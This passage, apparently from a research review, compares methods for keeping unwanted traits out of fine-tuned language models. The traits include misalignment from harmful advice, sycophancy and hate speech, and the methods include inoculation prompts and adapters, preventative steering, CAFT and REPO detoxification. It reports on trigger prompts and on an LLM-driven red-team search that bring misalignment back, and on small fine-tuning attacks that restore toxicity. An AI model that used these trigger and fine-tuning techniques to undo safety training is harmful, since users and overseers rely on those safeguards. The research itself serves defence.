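The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the trait. The projection is the same kind as in INLP, but it removes several directions at once. It applies both when the model computes its answer and when training computes the gradients, so the model has to learn the task without those directions. The developer removes the projection after training. Preventative steering and CAFT therefore change the activations in opposite ways to keep the same trait out of the weights.

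### Comparing prompts, steering, ablation and adapters

Riché and colleagues compared these methods in nine setups. In each, the training answers show a trait the model should learn and one it shouldn't. A method that prevented learning in general would score badly, because the model wouldn't learn the wanted trait either.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
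| Llama 3.1 70B | Academic references | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from dangerous sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
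| Gemma 2 27B, no chat training | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

They also introduced a method of their own, the inoculation adapter. They first train a low-rank adapter, as in LoRA, on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait. They then freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the mixed data. With W₀ for the original weights, the weights during training and after it are

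training: W₀ + Δ_trait + Δ_task

deployment: W₀ + Δ_task

Because Δ_trait already produces the unwanted trait, training puts little pressure on Δ_task to learn it. Two variants add gates, small trained components that set the strength of the frozen adapter for each token. In one variant, the gates also weaken the task adapter where they strengthen the frozen one.

For each setup, the researchers rescaled the results so that 0 meant no change from the original model. A score of 1 meant the level that training on clean data gives for the wanted trait, or the level that training on the mixed data gives for the unwanted trait. On average across the nine setups, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than prompting or preventative steering did. The variant with simple gates kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed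 the unwanted one more. The variant with both kinds of gating kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as well as preventative steering.

On average, CAFT did worse than the methods that supply the trait, and a penalty for changing the model's answers to neutral questions did worst of all. This suggests that whether a method supplies the trait or blocks it may matter more than whether it edits data or representations. Prompting, which works through the data, and preventative steering, which works through the activations, both offered a better balance than CAFT, which works through the activations as steering does.

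That conclusion is tentative because the results varied greatly between setups and the averages have wide confidence intervals. Riché and colleagues also changed how CAFT finds its directions. They compared activations with and without the trait adapter, kept up to five directions at each of three layers, and had a language model judge which ones represented the trait. CAFT might have worked better with a different choice of directions. In the four setups about misalignment, they reported the best of three versions of prompting and preventative steering, but they made only one plain adapter for each setup, which puts their own method at a disadvantage in the comparison.

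In the last three setups in the table, a prompt can't bring out the trait during training because Llama can't write in the cipher on request, Qwen refuses to produce hate speech, and the Gemma model follows instructions unreliably. Prompting was among the worst methods in these setups, and CAFT was slightly better. Preventative steering worked in two of the three, and the adapters performed well in all three. The training data in the cipher setup contained no ordinary French, but the models with adapters learned to write French without reliably learning the cipher.

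In a control that supports the proposed mechanism, a frozen adapter with random weights did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter for an unrelated trait sometimes helped, but it also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues think this may be the same problem as with prompts, where the model ties whatever it learns to something present only in training.

### Searching for unexpected triggers

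Removing an adapter removes anything the model had associated with it, whereas a user can always type something that resembles an inoculation prompt. Riché and colleagues therefore expected adapters to leave fewer triggers for the trait than inoculation prompts do. They tested three setups with system prompts that shouldn't bring out the trait. For a model inoculated with "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", these prompts included a negation ("You do not give dangerous extreme sports advice"), a similar sentence about safe advice, a sentence about cycling that used the word "dangerous", and one that gave the model a job in a sports shop.

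Some prompts change any model's behaviour, so the researchers define the strength of a trigger by comparison with the original model:

strength = (trained model with trigger − trained model without) − (original model with trigger − original model without)

For example, if a trigger raises the trait from 5% to 40% in the trained model and from 1% to 3% in the original, its strength is 35 − 2 = 33 percentage points.

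All four kinds of prompt brought the unwanted trait back after inoculation prompting, but none did after training with the plain adapter. With simple gates, some prompts weakly triggered the trait in one setup. With both kinds of gating, some clearly triggered it in two setups, though much less strongly than after inoculation prompting. The gates that preserved more of the wanted trait therefore also made the unwanted trait somewhat easier to bring back.

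The researchers had chosen these prompts by hand and might have missed others. In two setups, they had a language model search for ways to make several trained models misbehave, holding 20 conversations with each. They then tried the most harmful prompts from all the conversations on every model. These prompts did not significantly raise misalignment above the original model's level in models trained with the plain adapter or the one with simple gates. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that the triggers are absent.

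These methods change how a model behaves by default, but none of them stops it from showing the trait when someone asks for it directly. Even training on clean data made the models somewhat more likely to comply with such requests, perhaps because fine-tuning weakens their tendency to refuse.

### Erasing toxicity token by token

The methods described so far prevent a model from picking up a trait during fine-tuning. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to remove a trait the model already has. Their method, REPO, trains the model on prompts that each come with a toxic and a harmless continuation, with the goal of making its representations of the two indistinguishable. DPO uses the same kind of pairs to make the toxic continuation less likely.

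It trains a small network, the discriminator, to tell from each token's representation whether the token comes from a toxic continuation. The language model trains at the same time to make the discriminator fail, while keeping its predictions on harmless text close to the original model's:

total loss = α · (change on harmless text) − (1 − α) · (discriminator's error)

The model lowers this loss by increasing the discriminator's error. If the last layer represented a toxic continuation and the harmless one identically, both would lead to the same next word, so the model couldn't continue in a toxic direction.

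To test how easily toxicity returned, the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on ten toxic examples. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The original models scored 0.513 (GPT-2 Medium) and 0.486 (Gemma 2B). NPO stands for negative preference optimisation.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, edited | GPT-2 Medium, after ten examples | Gemma 2B, edited | Gemma 2B, after ten examples |
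|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

On GPT-2, the ten examples undid 29% of REPO's reduction in toxicity and 46% of DPO's. On Gemma, they undid 15% and 25%. After the attack, GPT-2 treated with circuit breaking was more toxic than the original model, and so was Gemma treated with RMU. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples barely changed the REPO models.

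Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also projected out the average difference between the edited and original activations, much like the repair that restored knowledge after RMU. This raised the toxicity of the GPT-2 model from 0.206 to 0.308 but had almost no effect on Gemma (0.215 to 0.217). Working on individual tokens seems to matter, because when the discriminator received averages over several tokens instead, the edit spread to harmless words and the trade-off between toxicity and fluency got worse.

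REPO resembles the adversarial training that failed to hide gender in BERT from a new classifier. REPO's discriminator has only 16 hidden units, so its failure doesn't show that a stronger one would also fail. A larger discriminator may make the edit more thorough. On GPT-2 Small, a two-layer discriminator reduced toxicity to 0.191, compared with 0.240 for a linear one.

Ten examples are also a very small attack compared with the fine-tuning O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore biology knowledge. Teaching a model a disposition may take far fewer examples than teaching it a body of knowledge, because the attacker has no facts to supply. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained without toxic text from the start, so we can't tell how much of the toxicity survived the edit and how much came from the ten examples.
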